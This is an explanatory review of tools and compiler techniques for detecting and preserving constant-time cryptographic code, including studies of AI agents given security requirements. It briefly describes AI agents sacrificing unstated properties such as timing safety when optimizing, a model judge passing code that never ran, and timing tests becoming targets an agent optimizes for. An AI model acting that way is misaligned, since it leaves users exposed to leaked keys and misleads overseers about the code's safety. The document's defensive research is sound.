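Ordinary tests would not catch an early exit that an agent added to a cryptographic library, but researchers have built dozens of tools that could. Some record a program's behaviour on different secrets and compare the recordings. Others track a secret through a single run, time the program, or analyse runs that nobody has tried. All miss some leaks, and a clean result applies only to the program, inputs and kinds of leakage that the tool examined.

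| Method | Tools | Usually examines | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace comparison | Microwalk, DATA | Binary | The secrets tried led to the same branches and memory addresses |
| Taint tracking | ctgrind, TIMECOP | Binary | No marked secret affected a branch or memory address in the runs tried |
| Statistical timing | dudect | Binary on a real processor | The measurements showed no clear difference between two groups of inputs |
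| Symbolic execution | Binsec/Rel | Binary | No violation exists on the paths explored |
| Static analysis | CT-LLVM, ct-verif | IR | No path through the IR contains a violation, if the tool's assumptions hold |

### Comparing recorded runs

Microwalk, which Geimer and Maurice used to test their compiler options, closely follows the definition of constant time. The tester writes a small program that calls a function with the same public input and different secrets. Microwalk records the branches and memory addresses in each run and compares the recordings.

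The tool also estimates how many bits of information about the secret the recordings reveal. *A Systematic Evaluation of Automated Tools for Side-Channel Vulnerabilities Detection* (Geimer, Vergnolle and colleagues, 2023) lists this method as mutual information analysis. Suppose a tester tries 16 secrets. If eight of them produce one recording and the other eight produce another, a recording reveals one bit about the secret. If all 16 recordings differ, a recording reveals log₂ 16 = 4 bits, the most that a test with 16 secrets can show.

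Trace comparison can easily miss a rare leak. If a program takes a different branch for one secret in 256, the chance that 16 random secrets all avoid that branch is (255/256)¹⁶, or about 94%.

Random numbers can cause false alarms. If a program draws new ones in each run, its recordings may differ even when the secret has no effect. DATA uses statistical tests to separate these differences from real leaks. Schneider and colleagues kept the random numbers fixed instead. They built their own tool because existing tools usually support only one processor architecture.

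Njungle, Kayang and colleagues (2026), in *DALC-CT*, propose a simpler comparison. Their tool counts how many instructions of each kind a function runs, and reports a violation if any count changes with the secret. It sorts instructions into 13 classes. Twelve cover loads, stores, quick arithmetic and slow arithmetic, each for integers, floating-point numbers and vectors, and the last covers branches and other jumps.

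In one test, the stored password was "secret" and the guesses were "secret" and "secure". A version with an early exit, compiled by GCC without optimization, performed 242 loads for the first guess and 153 for the second. The protected version performed 259 loads for each. The tool gave the expected answer on all 22 examples and needed at most five runs to expose a leak.

But counting discards the memory addresses and the order of the instructions. Reading a table at a secret position breaks the second rule of constant-time programming, but it takes one load whatever the position, so the counts stay the same. The tool also misses a branch on a secret if both sides run the same mix of instructions. Njungle and colleagues acknowledge that they don't cover cache effects, but they still call the method "sufficient for verifying all logical constant-time behavior", which is too strong.

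### Tracking a secret through a run

Valgrind, a widely used debugging tool, reports when a program's behaviour depends on memory that the program never initialized, because this is usually a bug. In 2010, Adam Langley adapted Valgrind to find side channels. The method, known as *taint tracking*, has four steps:

1. The tester marks the secret as uninitialized memory, although it holds a real key.
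2. Valgrind runs the compiled program and keeps track of every value calculated from the key.
3. If one of these values determines a branch or a memory address, Valgrind reports it.
4. The tester removes the mark from results that the program may reveal.

The last step matters even for the protected tag comparison. Its loop has no secret-dependent branch, but the server then accepts or rejects the message based on `diff`, which it calculated from the correct tag. Valgrind will report this branch unless the tester has marked the verdict as public.

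*These results must be false* (Fourné, De Almeida Braga and colleagues, 2024) reports that Langley's tool, ctgrind, no longer works with recent versions of Valgrind. TIMECOP uses the same method and does work with them. MemSan, a similar tool built into Clang, ignores any part of a program compiled without it, and Fourné and colleagues warn that it is easy to leave a part out by mistake.

Taint tracking flags a branch that depends on a secret whichever way the branch goes, so it needs only one run to catch a branch that goes a different way for one secret in 256, provided the run reaches that branch. Fourné and colleagues wrote a test program that draws a random number and branches on a secret for only one in 256 values of that number, so a single run would usually miss the branch.

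TIMECOP raises many false alarms because it tracks whether a value depends on a secret but ignores most limits on what the value can be. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified example from the signature scheme RYDE. The code sets the lowest bit of a secret number to 1 and then tests whether the number is zero. The number depends on the secret, but it can never be zero, so the program always takes the same path. Other false alarms occur because programs often store private keys together with public data, and the tester may mark all of it as secret.

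The version of TIMECOP in that study also didn't look for variable-time instructions, though a recent extension does.

### Timing the program

dudect runs a program many times and measures how long it takes. The tester chooses two groups of inputs. For a tag comparison, these could be guesses with a correct first byte and guesses with a wrong one. The tool then calculates Welch's t, which compares the difference between the groups' average times with the noise in the measurements:

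t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a group's mean time, s its standard deviation, and n its number of runs. Suppose the means are 1,002 and 1,000 cycles, both standard deviations are 20 cycles, and each group has 10,000 runs. Then

t = 2 / √(20²/10,000 + 20²/10,000) = 2 / √0.08 ≈ 7.1

Testers usually treat a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as strong evidence of a leak. The test can therefore detect even a 0.2% difference, although individual runs vary by much more.

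A t below 4.5 doesn't show that the program is safe. With 1,000 runs in each group, the same two-cycle difference gives a t of 2.2. If the standard deviation were 200 cycles, 10,000 runs per group would give 0.7, and reaching 4.5 would take about 405,000. Other programs running on the same machine can add a lot of noise, so Adjonyo and colleagues reserved processor cores for their measurements.

The results also depend on which groups of keys the tester compares. Comparing one fixed private key with random ones can cause false alarms for signature schemes, because their running time may depend on the matching public key. Adjonyo and colleagues instead grouped random keys by the value of a single bit. They tested three bits this way, so they could have missed a leak that depended on any other part of the key.

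Testing more bits would increase the risk of false alarms. Adjonyo and colleagues also used RTLF, a statistical tool that lets the tester set the false-alarm rate, and chose 9%. If the three tests are independent, a program with no leak has a 1 − 0.91³ ≈ 25% chance of failing at least one.

Timing tests don't need a leakage model, so they can detect a leak that comes from the processor itself, such as a multiplication that takes longer for some numbers. But they can't locate the leak in the code, and a bias in the measurements can look like a leak. Adjonyo and colleagues recommend them as a "last line of defense", after other tools have found what they can.

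### Reasoning about runs nobody has tried

Binsec/Rel uses *symbolic execution*, which treats inputs as unknowns instead of giving them particular values. It follows two copies of a binary that have the same public input but may have different secrets. At each branch, a logic solver looks for a pair of secrets that would send the copies different ways. If the solver finds one, the tool reports a violation and gives the pair as evidence. If the solver proves no such pair exists, the analysis continues. The tool checks memory addresses the same way.

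This method avoids the false alarm in RYDE, because the solver can prove that the number is never zero. Another simplified example from RYDE adds 4,352 to eight secret bits, giving a number x between 4,352 and 4,607. A loop then runs ⌈log₂ x⌉ times, which is always 13 because x lies between 2¹² and 2¹³. TIMECOP reported this loop as a violation, but Binsec/Rel2, the newer version of Binsec/Rel, did not.

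Such precision takes time. A program may have more paths than the tool can explore, and cryptographic code produces especially difficult formulas because its calculations are designed to be hard to reverse.

Static analysis tools such as CT-LLVM can cover every path without running the program, inferring from the code which values might depend on a secret. They often approximate, for example when they can't determine whether two pointers refer to the same memory, which can cause false alarms. ct-verif combines two copies of a program into one and tries to prove that both copies always take the same branches and access the same memory addresses.

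Both tools analyze LLVM's IR, so they miss any leak that the compiler's back end adds later, such as a branch made from a `select`.

Ordinary constant-time tools also don't cover the speculative paths that Spectre exploits. Fourné and colleagues report that more than two dozen other tools cover these paths but have similar usability problems.

### Checking every binary

Compilers can add leaks after the source code and IR have passed a check, so testers need to examine the binary that people will run. A new compiler version produces a new binary, and the old result doesn't apply to it. In *Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis*, Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues compiled the same functions with four versions of Clang and read the machine code to see which builds leaked. The table shows three of the functions, compiled for 64-bit x86 and optimized for size.

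| Function | Clang 10 | Clang 14 | Clang 18 | Clang 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM message conversion | No leak | No leak | Leak | Leak |
| BearSSL scalar check | No leak | Leak | Leak | Leak |
| Sorting | No leak | No leak | Leak | No leak |

Dankbaar found that failures became more common with newer versions of Clang, but an upgrade can also remove a leak, as it did for the sorting function. The compiler's settings matter as much as its version. None of the eight functions with constant-time source code leaked when compiled without optimization, so testing only an unoptimized build would have missed every leak that Clang introduced.

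Even when a tool checks the right binary, it detects only the kinds of leak it looks for. *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* describes a case in which GCC recombined the shares of a secret bit, which could have exposed the bit through the processor's power consumption. A constant-time tool would not have detected this change because it added no secret-dependent branch or memory access.

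### How a decompiler can hide or invent a leak

Only half of the 34 tools that Geimer and colleagues classified can analyze binaries. To use one of the others on a binary, a tester can first run a decompiler, which translates machine code back into IR or source code. But decompilers simplify programs to make them readable, which can remove a leak before the analysis begins.

Arranz-Olmos and colleagues demonstrated this with the ML-KEM code from which Purnal had recovered a key. The decompiler RetDec replaced the secret-dependent branch with a conditional choice, which normally compiles to a conditional move. ct-verif then correctly reported that the decompiled program was constant-time, even though the binary was not.

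The researchers tested five decompilers on this program and four smaller ones. Each decompiler removed at least two of the five leaks, and RetDec removed them all. One program's binary read from a secret address but never used the result, so all five decompilers deleted the read as useless.

A decompiler can also invent a leak by turning a harmless conditional move into a branch.

To avoid both problems, Arranz-Olmos and colleagues switched off the RetDec passes that hid leaks in their tests and combined the modified decompiler with CT-LLVM. The results matched their manual inspection for all 160 binaries, whereas unmodified RetDec hid most of the leaks. On average, the decompiled code became about four times as long, and the analysis took 73% more time. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the binaries came from only ten functions, and the researchers had used one of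 these, the ML-KEM function, to decide which passes to switch off.

Some analysis tools have the same weakness because they convert programs internally before checking them. ct-verif's converter deletes unused reads, so the tool accepted a small C function that read from a secret address and ignored the result. The converter in Binsec, the framework behind Binsec/Rel, removes a branch if both outcomes lead to the same place. Binsec therefore accepted a program with such a branch on a secret, even though researchers showed that an attacker could learn the secret from the processor's branch predictor. They don't expect such code to appear in real libraries by accident, but a malicious contributor could add it on purpose.

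### Do the tools find real leaks?

Geimer and colleagues wanted to know why people were still finding side channels by hand when so many tools existed. They ran five tools on 25 cryptographic operations from three libraries, and then on reproductions of four vulnerabilities published between 2017 and 2022. Most of the tools struggled with public-key cryptography, and three problems caused many of the failures to find known vulnerabilities:

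- **Vector instructions.** Fast cryptographic code often processes several numbers with one instruction, and some tools can't interpret these instructions.
- **Secrets created inside the program.** A function that generates a key doesn't receive one as input, so the tester has nothing to mark or vary.
- **Implicit flows.** A program may set x to 1 if a secret bit is 1 and to 0 otherwise, then read a table at position x. Nothing copies the secret into x, so a tool that follows only calculations can miss the secret-dependent read.

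Adjonyo and colleagues tested newer code, which came from a search by the US standards agency NIST for more signature schemes that resist quantum computers. They ran TIMECOP, Binsec/Rel2, dudect and RTLF on the signing functions of the candidates, covering 302 variants of 15 schemes, though not every tool ran on every variant. For the two tools that can locate a leak, they also checked a sample of the alerts by hand:

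| | TIMECOP | Binsec/Rel2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct alerts in the binaries | 10,247 | 598 |
| Alerts checked by hand | 76 | 24 |
| False alarms among those checked | 67.1% | 0% |

Binsec/Rel2 was more precise, and its alerts were very reliable, but it covered much less code. It always reached its 30-minute limit or ran out of memory before it finished exploring a program, even though the researchers had simplified the task by fixing the public data and treating only one byte of the key as secret. In the sample, TIMECOP found 25 genuine secret-dependent branches and memory accesses. Binsec/Rel2 found 12 of these and never reached the code containing the other 13, so a clean result from it was little evidence that a program had no such leaks.

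Adjonyo and colleagues suggest starting with Binsec/Rel2's alerts, then using TIMECOP's alerts for the code that Binsec/Rel2 didn't reach. Manual review can also be wrong. The researchers judged one of the RYDE alerts to be genuine, and the scheme's developers agreed, but Binsec/Rel2 later proved that the program always takes the same path.

The team reported 26 issues to the developers of the schemes, who fixed five and acknowledged ten others without fixing them. The developers considered nine harmless and did not respond to the other two reports. Many of the harmless cases involved rejection sampling, in which a program keeps drawing values until it gets one it can use. The number of attempts may depend on a secret, but the program discards the failed values, so an attacker usually learns nothing useful.

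All five leaks the developers fixed were memory accesses at secret positions, and all were already in the source code, so the study is good evidence that the tools can find programmers' mistakes but weaker evidence that they can find leaks compilers introduce. dudect raised no alert for LESS or Mirath, two of the schemes with these leaks. A likely reason is that a table lookup takes about the same time at every position if the whole table is in the cache. An attacker who can empty the cache or watch it from another program may still learn the position.

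### Why developers seldom use the tools

In *They're not that hard to mitigate*, Jancar, Fourné and colleagues (2022) surveyed 44 developers of 27 prominent open-source cryptographic libraries. The developers knew how serious timing attacks can be, but often put other work first because protecting their code seemed to take a huge amount of time. Very few used tools that check for timing leaks. Fourné and colleagues quote a common complaint that these tools are "not really usable by mere mortals yet".

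Fourné and colleagues studied what makes the tools hard to use by giving six of them to graduate students who knew C and constant-time programming. Each student had up to eight hours to check and repair ten small programs, and another eight to audit parts of two real libraries. Of the 31 students who started, 24 produced usable results. No tool stood out as easy to use, and the difficulties kept students from using the tools effectively.

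Some obstacles came from the tools' limited output. dudect gives only a statistical result for the whole function, and the version of Binsec/Rel in the study identified the leaking machine instruction but not the secret involved. Other obstacles arose because some tools analyze only part of a program. In one exercise, the program compared secrets with `memcmp`, and the researchers expected tools that can't analyze shared libraries to miss the violation.

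Professional developers might do better than students, but they would also have to install the tools, which the researchers had done for the students. ct-verif, for example, needs particular versions of other software that its documentation doesn't name. The tools also differ in speed. On one implementation of an elliptic-curve algorithm, one tool took 0.38 seconds and another took 225 seconds, which matters if the check has to run after every edit.

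### Tools for other lost properties

Constant-time tools don't check whether a compiler has deleted a bounds check or a key wipe. Wang's team built Stack to find checks that a compiler may delete because of undefined behaviour. Oh and Kim (2026) test the compiler itself in *Detecting Compiler-Introduced Security Bugs via IR Mutation and Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*.

Their tool, CISBFuzz, starts with the IR of a small program that contains a security check. It makes a random change, such as reordering two instructions or replacing a number with LLVM's `undef`, which stands for an unspecified value. It compiles the changed program with and without optimization, then runs both versions on many inputs. If the optimized version crashes or gives a different output, an optimization may have removed or damaged the check. The tool needs many inputs because a missing check may affect only some of them.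 For example, a missing overflow check changes the program's behavior only when a number overflows.

Oh and Kim created 340 variants of 34 programs and discarded 110 that were already broken without optimization. They tested the other 230 for an hour each and found 23 cases in LLVM 18. Four of these appeared only when the tool tried many inputs. LLVM's maintainers closed all 23 reports because they considered the behaviour intended and held programmers responsible for avoiding undefined behaviour.

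The maintainers have a reasonable case. In the paper's main example, the original program checks whether a + 10 is greater than a. CISBFuzz replaced the first a with `undef`, so the check no longer protected anything by the time LLVM removed it. Oh and Kim concede that a compiler might never produce such IR from real source code, but argue that LLVM should handle all valid IR safely because future languages and tools may produce it.

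CISBFuzz relies on crashes and differences in output, so it can't detect a timing leak or a deleted key wipe. To find a deleted wipe, a tester has to search memory after the program has finished with the key, or examine what the compiler removed. Yang and colleagues took the second approach with their modified Clang, but they still had to judge which of the deleted stores were meant to protect a secret.

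## How can an unstated security property be written down?

Before a tool can report a timing leak, somebody has to tell it which data are secret. A compiler or an AI agent needs the same information to avoid creating the leak. "This function must run in constant time" is too vague for either purpose, because it leaves four questions open. For the comparison of authentication tags, the answers could be:

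| Question | Answer for the tag comparison |
|---|---|
| Which data are secret? | The correct tag. The received tag, its length and the final verdict are public. |
| What can the attacker observe? | The branches taken, the memory addresses used, and the inputs to variable-time instructions |
| Where must the property hold? | In the compiled program, on named processors, with a named compiler and settings |
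| How will somebody check it? | By taint tracking on that program, with both matching and non-matching tags |

Valgrind has a notation for the first answer. In this C test, `tags_match` is the function under examination:

```
VALGRIND_MAKE_MEM_UNDEFINED(correct, 16);
ok = tags_match(received, correct);
VALGRIND_MAKE_MEM_DEFINED(&ok, sizeof ok);
if (ok) accept(); else reject();
```

The first line marks the correct tag as secret, and the third marks the result as public. Valgrind reports the branch that ends the loop if `tags_match` stops at the first mismatch, but should report nothing if it goes through all 16 bytes.

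The third line has to release as little as possible. The variable `diff` combines the differences between all 16 pairs of bytes, so a zero in its lowest bit means that the lowest bit of every byte in the guess was right. If the programmer made `diff` public instead, Valgrind would accept code that branched on this information.

The test leaves the other questions open. Valgrind's leakage model leaves out variable-time instructions, and the test covers only the machine it runs on. The marks also don't restrict the compiler, which could still add an early exit to the next build.

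### Hints and workarounds

C has no direct way to tell a compiler that a value is secret. A value barrier only hides information from the compiler, whereas the keyword `volatile` is at least a request to keep every access to a variable. But Simon and colleagues cite a discussion in which LLVM developers concluded that a compiler may delete a `volatile` write if the variable is local, no other code can reach it, and the program never reads the written value. The final wipe of a local key could meet these conditions.

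Inline assembly, machine instructions written inside C or Rust code, gives programmers more control. RustCrypto, the collection of Rust packages that includes cmov, uses it on Intel and Arm processors. In the discussion of Trail of Bits' *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support*, a request for comments on a new compiler feature, a lead developer of RustCrypto wrote that its portable code for other processors comes with no guarantee. However, another developer noted in the same discussion that LLVM has examined inline assembly since about 2010 and may replace some of it on x86.

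C now lets programmers state that memory must be wiped. C23, the 2023 version of the standard, added `memset_explicit`, which fills memory like `memset` but which compilers are not supposed to delete. C11 had a similar function, `memset_s`, but Simon and colleagues found that few compilers supported it. The need for such a function is growing because, according to LLVM's *Clang Release Notes*, version 23.1.0 deletes writes to C++ objects at the end of their lives more aggressively than before. If an object clears its own key with an ordinary `memset` just before the program destroys the object, the compiler could delete that call.

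`memset_explicit` clears only the memory that the programmer names, so copies of the key may remain in registers or elsewhere on the stack. Participants in the Trail of Bits discussion disagreed about how much this matters because they disagreed about what the attacker can observe, the second question in the table. The RustCrypto developer found it odd to worry about an attacker who can read a machine's memory during a cryptographic operation, and thought that wiping was mostly about complying with rules. Another participant replied that a later function might accidentally expose the leftover copies, for instance by using an uninitialized buffer.

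Programmers can use compiler options to set a few more requirements for a whole file at once. For common processors, the Open Source Security Foundation's *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* (2026) recommends `-fzero-call-used-regs=used-gpr`. With this option, each function clears the general-purpose registers it used before returning to its caller. For production code, the guide also recommends options that keep null-pointer checks and make overflow predictable. None of the options in its summary concerns timing.

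### A choice the compiler must not turn into a branch

Trail of Bits' proposal is a function called `__builtin_ct_select(condition, a, b)`. It returns `a` if the condition is true and `b` otherwise, and it tells the compiler to make the choice without a branch. An ordinary masked select computes the same result, but the compiler can't tell that the mask is there for security. On the best-supported processors, the new function is designed to survive compilation in four steps:

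1. Clang translates the call into a special IR operation, `llvm.ct.select`. Passes such as loop unswitching look for ordinary `select` instructions, so they don't act on it. The design also gives the operation side effects, at least as far as LLVM is concerned, which stops the optimizer from moving or copying it.
2. The back end converts the IR into a graph and simplifies it. Akshay K (2026), in *Add llvm.ct.select intrinsic with generic SelectionDAG lowering*, explains that the proposers disabled simplifications that might merge or remove the constant-time choice.
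3. The back end keeps a placeholder in the program until it has assigned values to registers. It then replaces the placeholder with a conditional move or, on 32-bit Arm, with mask arithmetic. By this time, the pass that turns conditional moves into branches has already run.
4. The back end bundles the new instructions together so that later passes don't look inside or change them.

*Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* (Alexandre, 2025) shows the effect on a loop that reads every entry of a table but keeps only one. With the usual mask, Clang added a branch that depended on the secret position. With the new function, the compiled x86 loop used a conditional move that read the entry on every iteration.

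Other processors, including RISC-V and MIPS, get a fallback. If T and F are the two values and the mask is all ones or all zeros, the compiler calculates

F XOR ((T XOR F) AND mask)

With T = 1100 and F = 1010, T XOR F is 0110. A mask of ones gives 1010 XOR 0110 = 1100, which is T, and a mask of zeros leaves F unchanged. The compiler produces this arithmetic at step 2 and then runs its regular passes. Trail of Bits acknowledges that on some processors, such as RISC-V, a later pass might still turn the arithmetic into a branch. The protection is therefore weakest on the processors where Schneider and colleagues found leaks to be most common.

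Trail of Bits originally planned for the compiler to stop with an error on any processor without full support. An error is less convenient than a fallback, but the programmer would know from it that the guarantee was missing.

Even with full support, the function covers only one operation, so the programmer still has to compute the condition safely and keep the result out of later branches. The proposal covers both remote attackers and attackers on the same machine, but only leaks through branches. One participant added that a program should load both values and then choose between them, because choosing between their addresses would make the next memory access depend on the secret.

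Reviewing the code, Tatham (2025) pointed out that the time should be independent of the two values as well as the condition. Tatham is an LLVM developer who also maintains PuTTY, a program for logging in to remote machines.

Trail of Bits reports that the function preserved constant-time execution at every optimization level that ETH Zürich researchers tried in initial tests. The company calls the slowdown "minimal" for most operations but gives no figures.

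### Has LLVM adopted it?

As of December 2026, no LLVM release appears to include the function. Trail of Bits published its request for comments in August 2025 and later announced that the feature would be in a future release. On 22 May 2026, the Clang part was still an open pull request, and an automated report from LLVM (2026) showed that it failed one test, the one written for the new function.

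The Clang 23.1.0 release notes list many new built-in functions, but not `__builtin_ct_select`. The LLVM release notes for the same version don't list `llvm.ct.select` among the changes to the IR. An undated commit in a copy of LLVM's code adds the IR operation and the fallback, but it isn't clear whether that commit reached LLVM's main branch. The operation could still appear in a later release.

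Some of the delay was procedural. Akshay K explained in February 2026 that the work had stalled because nobody had updated it to address the reviewers' comments. The proposers had twice asked for permission to commit code directly but hadn't received it because they had no history of contributions.

### Why compiler developers objected

The most important objection came from Eli Friedman, an LLVM developer, who argued in the discussion of the proposal that LLVM has no model of what it means to "use" a value that needs constant-time treatment. Even if the compiler handles the choice correctly, it could introduce another instruction that handles the same secret unsafely. Friedman wanted a new type of IR value that allows only certain operations. Suppressing one or two optimizations would probably solve 99% of the problems people were likely to see, but Friedman doubted that users of a cryptography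 feature would be happy with that. In November 2025, Friedman was "still generally skeptical of this approach" (Friedman, 2025, *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*).

One participant answered that cryptographers who write in C currently put up with all the problems and would be "thrilled" to have 99% of them solved. Another agreed that a complete guarantee needs secret types, but considered them a lot of work and favored adding the constant-time choice first, since secret types would need it anyway. Adding it first seems right, provided that programmers don't mistake the smaller guarantee for the larger one.

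Developers had other reasons for caution:

- **Compilers may drop annotations.** A simpler design would attach a "constant-time" label to the existing `select` instruction. But LLVM's passes may discard such labels, which is harmless when a label only permits extra speed and dangerous when it carries a security requirement. Somebody suggested copying the flags that permit faster but less exact arithmetic, and Arsenault (2026) replied that LLVM can drop those too.
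- **Safe optimizations need duplicates.** One reviewer noted that LLVM can turn some choices between true-or-false values into plain logic without creating a leak. The proposers disabled this for the new operation to be cautious. Getting the speed back could mean writing and maintaining a second, security-aware version of many optimizations.
- **Performance hints are not guarantees.** A developer wanted a branch-free choice for fast code and proposed adding it for that purpose, with cryptography as a side benefit. Another warned against combining the two. LLVM already lets programmers mark a choice as unpredictable, which encourages the compiler to avoid a branch but doesn't forbid one.

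An earlier proposal, *[RFC] Constant Time Execution Guarantees in LLVM*, would have let programmers label an entire function. The compiler would avoid adding variable-time operations to it, or report an error if it couldn't find suitable instructions. After studying OpenSSL and BoringSSL, its proposer came to prefer separate constant-time operations, because cryptographic code looked very different from other programs. The RustCrypto developer also worried that labeling whole functions would make it hard to mix secret and public data, since programmers want ordinary fast operations for the public data.

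### Types for secrets

A secret type labels the data, so the label applies wherever the data go. Tatham told the other developers that this was what a cryptographic programmer would want most. A compiler with secret types could report an error when a programmer accidentally leaks a secret by branching on it, and it could avoid optimizations that leak secrets. Loops whose length is public would still compile as usual.

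Two research languages, FaCT and Jasmin, already work this way. FaCT has `secret` and `public` labels, and it rejects a program that uses a secret as an array index. A programmer may write an ordinary `if` on a secret, and the FaCT compiler replaces it with constant-time arithmetic. Jasmin is closer to assembly and gives the programmer detailed control over the instructions. A checker uses similar labels to find branches and memory addresses that depend on secrets.

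Neither FaCT nor Jasmin is a simple replacement for C. Trail of Bits notes that FaCT's compiler passes its output to LLVM, whose back end can then introduce the same leaks as it does in C code. Jasmin's compiler avoids LLVM by producing assembly itself, and researchers have proved that it preserves constant-time execution, but the assembly isn't portable.

Clang 23.1.0 has an experimental attribute that lets programmers specify, as part of a type, whether its numbers wrap around or stop the program when they overflow. So a mainstream C compiler can accept a property stated in a type, but a secrecy type would be harder to add because secrecy would have to follow a value through every later calculation.

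### What processors promise in return

A compiler can choose safe instructions only if the processor's manufacturer has promised that they are safe. Arm and Intel make this promise through special modes. While Arm's data-independent timing mode (DIT) is on, the time taken by the instructions on a published list doesn't depend on the data they handle. Intel's equivalent, Data Operand Independent Timing (DOIT), also has such a list, but switching on Intel's mode requires operating-system privileges. Not every Arm or Intel processor has such a mode.

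When a manufacturer declares that a processor supports RISC-V's Zkt extension, it guarantees that the listed instructions always run in time that doesn't depend on their data. Software doesn't have to turn on a mode. The list includes addition, logical operations, shifts and multiplication, but not division, branches, or memory reads and writes. A masked select therefore needs only listed instructions, as long as the compiler doesn't turn it into a branch.

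Trail of Bits left the Arm and Intel modes out of its proposal because it thinks programmers should control them. Tatham agreed about the Arm mode. Switching the mode on may take time, so a program might switch it on once, run several cryptographic functions, and then switch it off. The compiler must keep these operations in order, because a calculation moved to before the mode is switched on would lose the guarantee.

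These modes don't cover every way a processor can leak secrets. On Apple's M1 and M2, DIT didn't control the data-dependent prefetcher that the GoFetch attack exploited. *Secret Types Require OS-Backed Secrecy Code Sections*, a paper co-written by a participant in the discussion, proposes that programmers mark the parts of a program that handle secrets, and that the operating system supply the code that runs when the program enters and leaves those parts. An operating system update could then protect existing programs from newly discovered leaks. The paper doesn't test the idea experimentally.

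### Requirements for AI agents

People usually give AI agents their requirements in prose. Unlike a C compiler, an agent can read all four answers in the table and turn a vague requirement into specific code. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) tested how much it helps to state security requirements before a model writes a program. Farinha wanted to find out whether models write insecure code because they are unable to write secure code or because they don't know which properties the task requires.

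The requirements came from Farinha's own security manual. A server selected those that seemed to match each task, without access to the benchmark tests. In the first experiment, an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 wrote short Python programs for 59 tasks from the DualGauge benchmark. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 web applications for BaxBench, which runs real exploits against the finished programs.

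| Result | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DualGauge: passed all security tests | 26 of 59 | 46 of 59 |
| DualGauge: passed all functional tests | 25 of 59 | 20 of 59 |
| DualGauge: passed both | 12 of 59 | 18 of 59 |
| BaxBench: passed the functional tests | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| BaxBench: passed them with no successful exploit | 17 of 28 | 18 of 28 |

The security improvement on DualGauge was statistically significant. On BaxBench, the share of functionally correct programs without a successful exploit rose from 65% to 86%, but the two figures cover different sets of programs. Among programs for which every security test finished, exploits succeeded against 9 of 23 without the requirements and 3 of 18 with them. More tests failed to finish with the requirements because the stricter programs rejected the inputs that the exploits needed.

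Neither benchmark showed a significant increase in programs that were both correct and secure, but the requirements may still have had this benefit. With 28 tasks, the BaxBench experiment had only about a 14% chance of detecting an improvement of 12.5 percentage points.

On BaxBench, the requirements also caused six applications that had worked without them to fail tests. Two contained ordinary programming errors. The other four were stricter than the tests allowed. For example, one required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used `pass1`. Whether the stricter behavior is a loss depends on which rule the user wanted, and the task description didn't specify one.

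A task about Fibonacci numbers shows how an agent can interpret a vague requirement. One requirement called for "controlled failure" but didn't mention a limit on the input, and the agent added a limit of 100,000. Without the requirements, the agent wrote a program that ran on a huge input until the test system stopped it after 60 seconds. A model acting as judge passed both programs.

That judge is one reason to treat the DualGauge results with caution. In two tasks, it marked every security test as passed even though the code had never run. Farinha also designed the system being tested, and the model wrote only one program per task in each condition.

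Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, got a less encouraging result with other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the models for secure production code and named the types of weakness to avoid, but Semgrep flagged 23% of the programs as vulnerable. It still flagged more than 13% of the programs that passed their unit tests.

These rates probably exaggerate the risk in ordinary work, because the researchers chose the SecureForge tasks by looking for ones that had led models to write vulnerable programs. The two studies are compatible, partly for this reason and partly because written requirements can make code more secure without making it reliably secure.

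Einstein and colleagues then improved the instructions automatically. A model read Semgrep's findings, rewrote the instructions and tried again, and the procedure kept the versions that worked best. The final instructions reduced the vulnerability rate by up to 48% and barely changed how often programs passed their tests. They also helped on 203 tasks based on real requests to coding agents. But the researchers used Semgrep both to guide the rewriting and to evaluate the result, so the instructions may be less effective against flaws that Semgrep can't detect. Nothing would lead such a procedure to add a rule about timing leaks if its scanner never reported one.

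Neither study rewarded models for speed or measured side channels. Their results support stating requirements to agents, but don't show whether an agent under pressure to make code faster would follow a constant-time rule.

### Can a list of requirements be complete?

Farinha's study also illustrates the main objection to written requirements. For one BaxBench task, the server supplied 41 requirements, but none covered regular expressions, text-search patterns that can take extremely long to match on certain inputs. The program failed a test with a malicious pattern, as did the version without requirements. It passed when the prompt named that weakness, but whoever wrote the prompt knew what the test would check.

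A longer list may not solve the problem, because in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model a strong optimizer could still sacrifice whatever remains unlisted. A list of 41 requirements can be much better than none and still omit an important one.

A general statement can cover cases that its author didn't foresee. The definition of constant time forbids every difference in leakage between two secrets, including differences nobody has thought of, without listing early exits, skipped XORs or any other trick. The definition still covers only the leakage in its model, and models that cover branches and addresses omit the effects of power use on a processor's clock speed. But many programs can share one leakage model, so correcting the model can help them all.

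Another approach is to reverse the default. In the review of `llvm.ct.select`, Tatham suggested labelling the operations that *don't* need constant-time treatment. Almost every operation in an ordinary program would carry the label, and the compiler would protect the rest. If a pass dropped a label, the program would become slower but not less secure. Akshay K found the idea interesting but worried that it would complicate optimization and might not suit LLVM's design.

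A project could apply the same principle to an AI agent by listing the files that it may optimize and putting everything else off limits. If the project forgot to list a file, some code would stay slower than necessary, which is less harmful than the leaked key that could result from forgetting a security requirement. The project would still need to know which files are safe to list. That is easier for a video player than for a cryptographic library, where the slow code is often also the security-critical code.

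## Can an optimizer be made to preserve a property it would otherwise lose?

Compilers can be made to preserve such a property. Researchers have proved that a modified version of a real C compiler keeps constant-time code constant-time, and the modifications slowed compiled programs by only about 1.5%. But that compiler optimizes much less than GCC or Clang. AI agents can now prove that the code they write gives the right outputs, but in three studies from 2026 none of those proofs covered timing. One of the three added an automatic test for timing leaks, which guarantees less than a proof and becomes part of what the agent optimizes for.

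### Adding leakage to a program's meaning

CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that it doesn't change what programs do. The proof is about 100,000 lines long and took six person-years. It covers only ordinary behaviour, so it doesn't rule out new timing leaks. *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (Barthe, Blazy and colleagues, 2020) extended the proof to show that compilation also preserves constant time.

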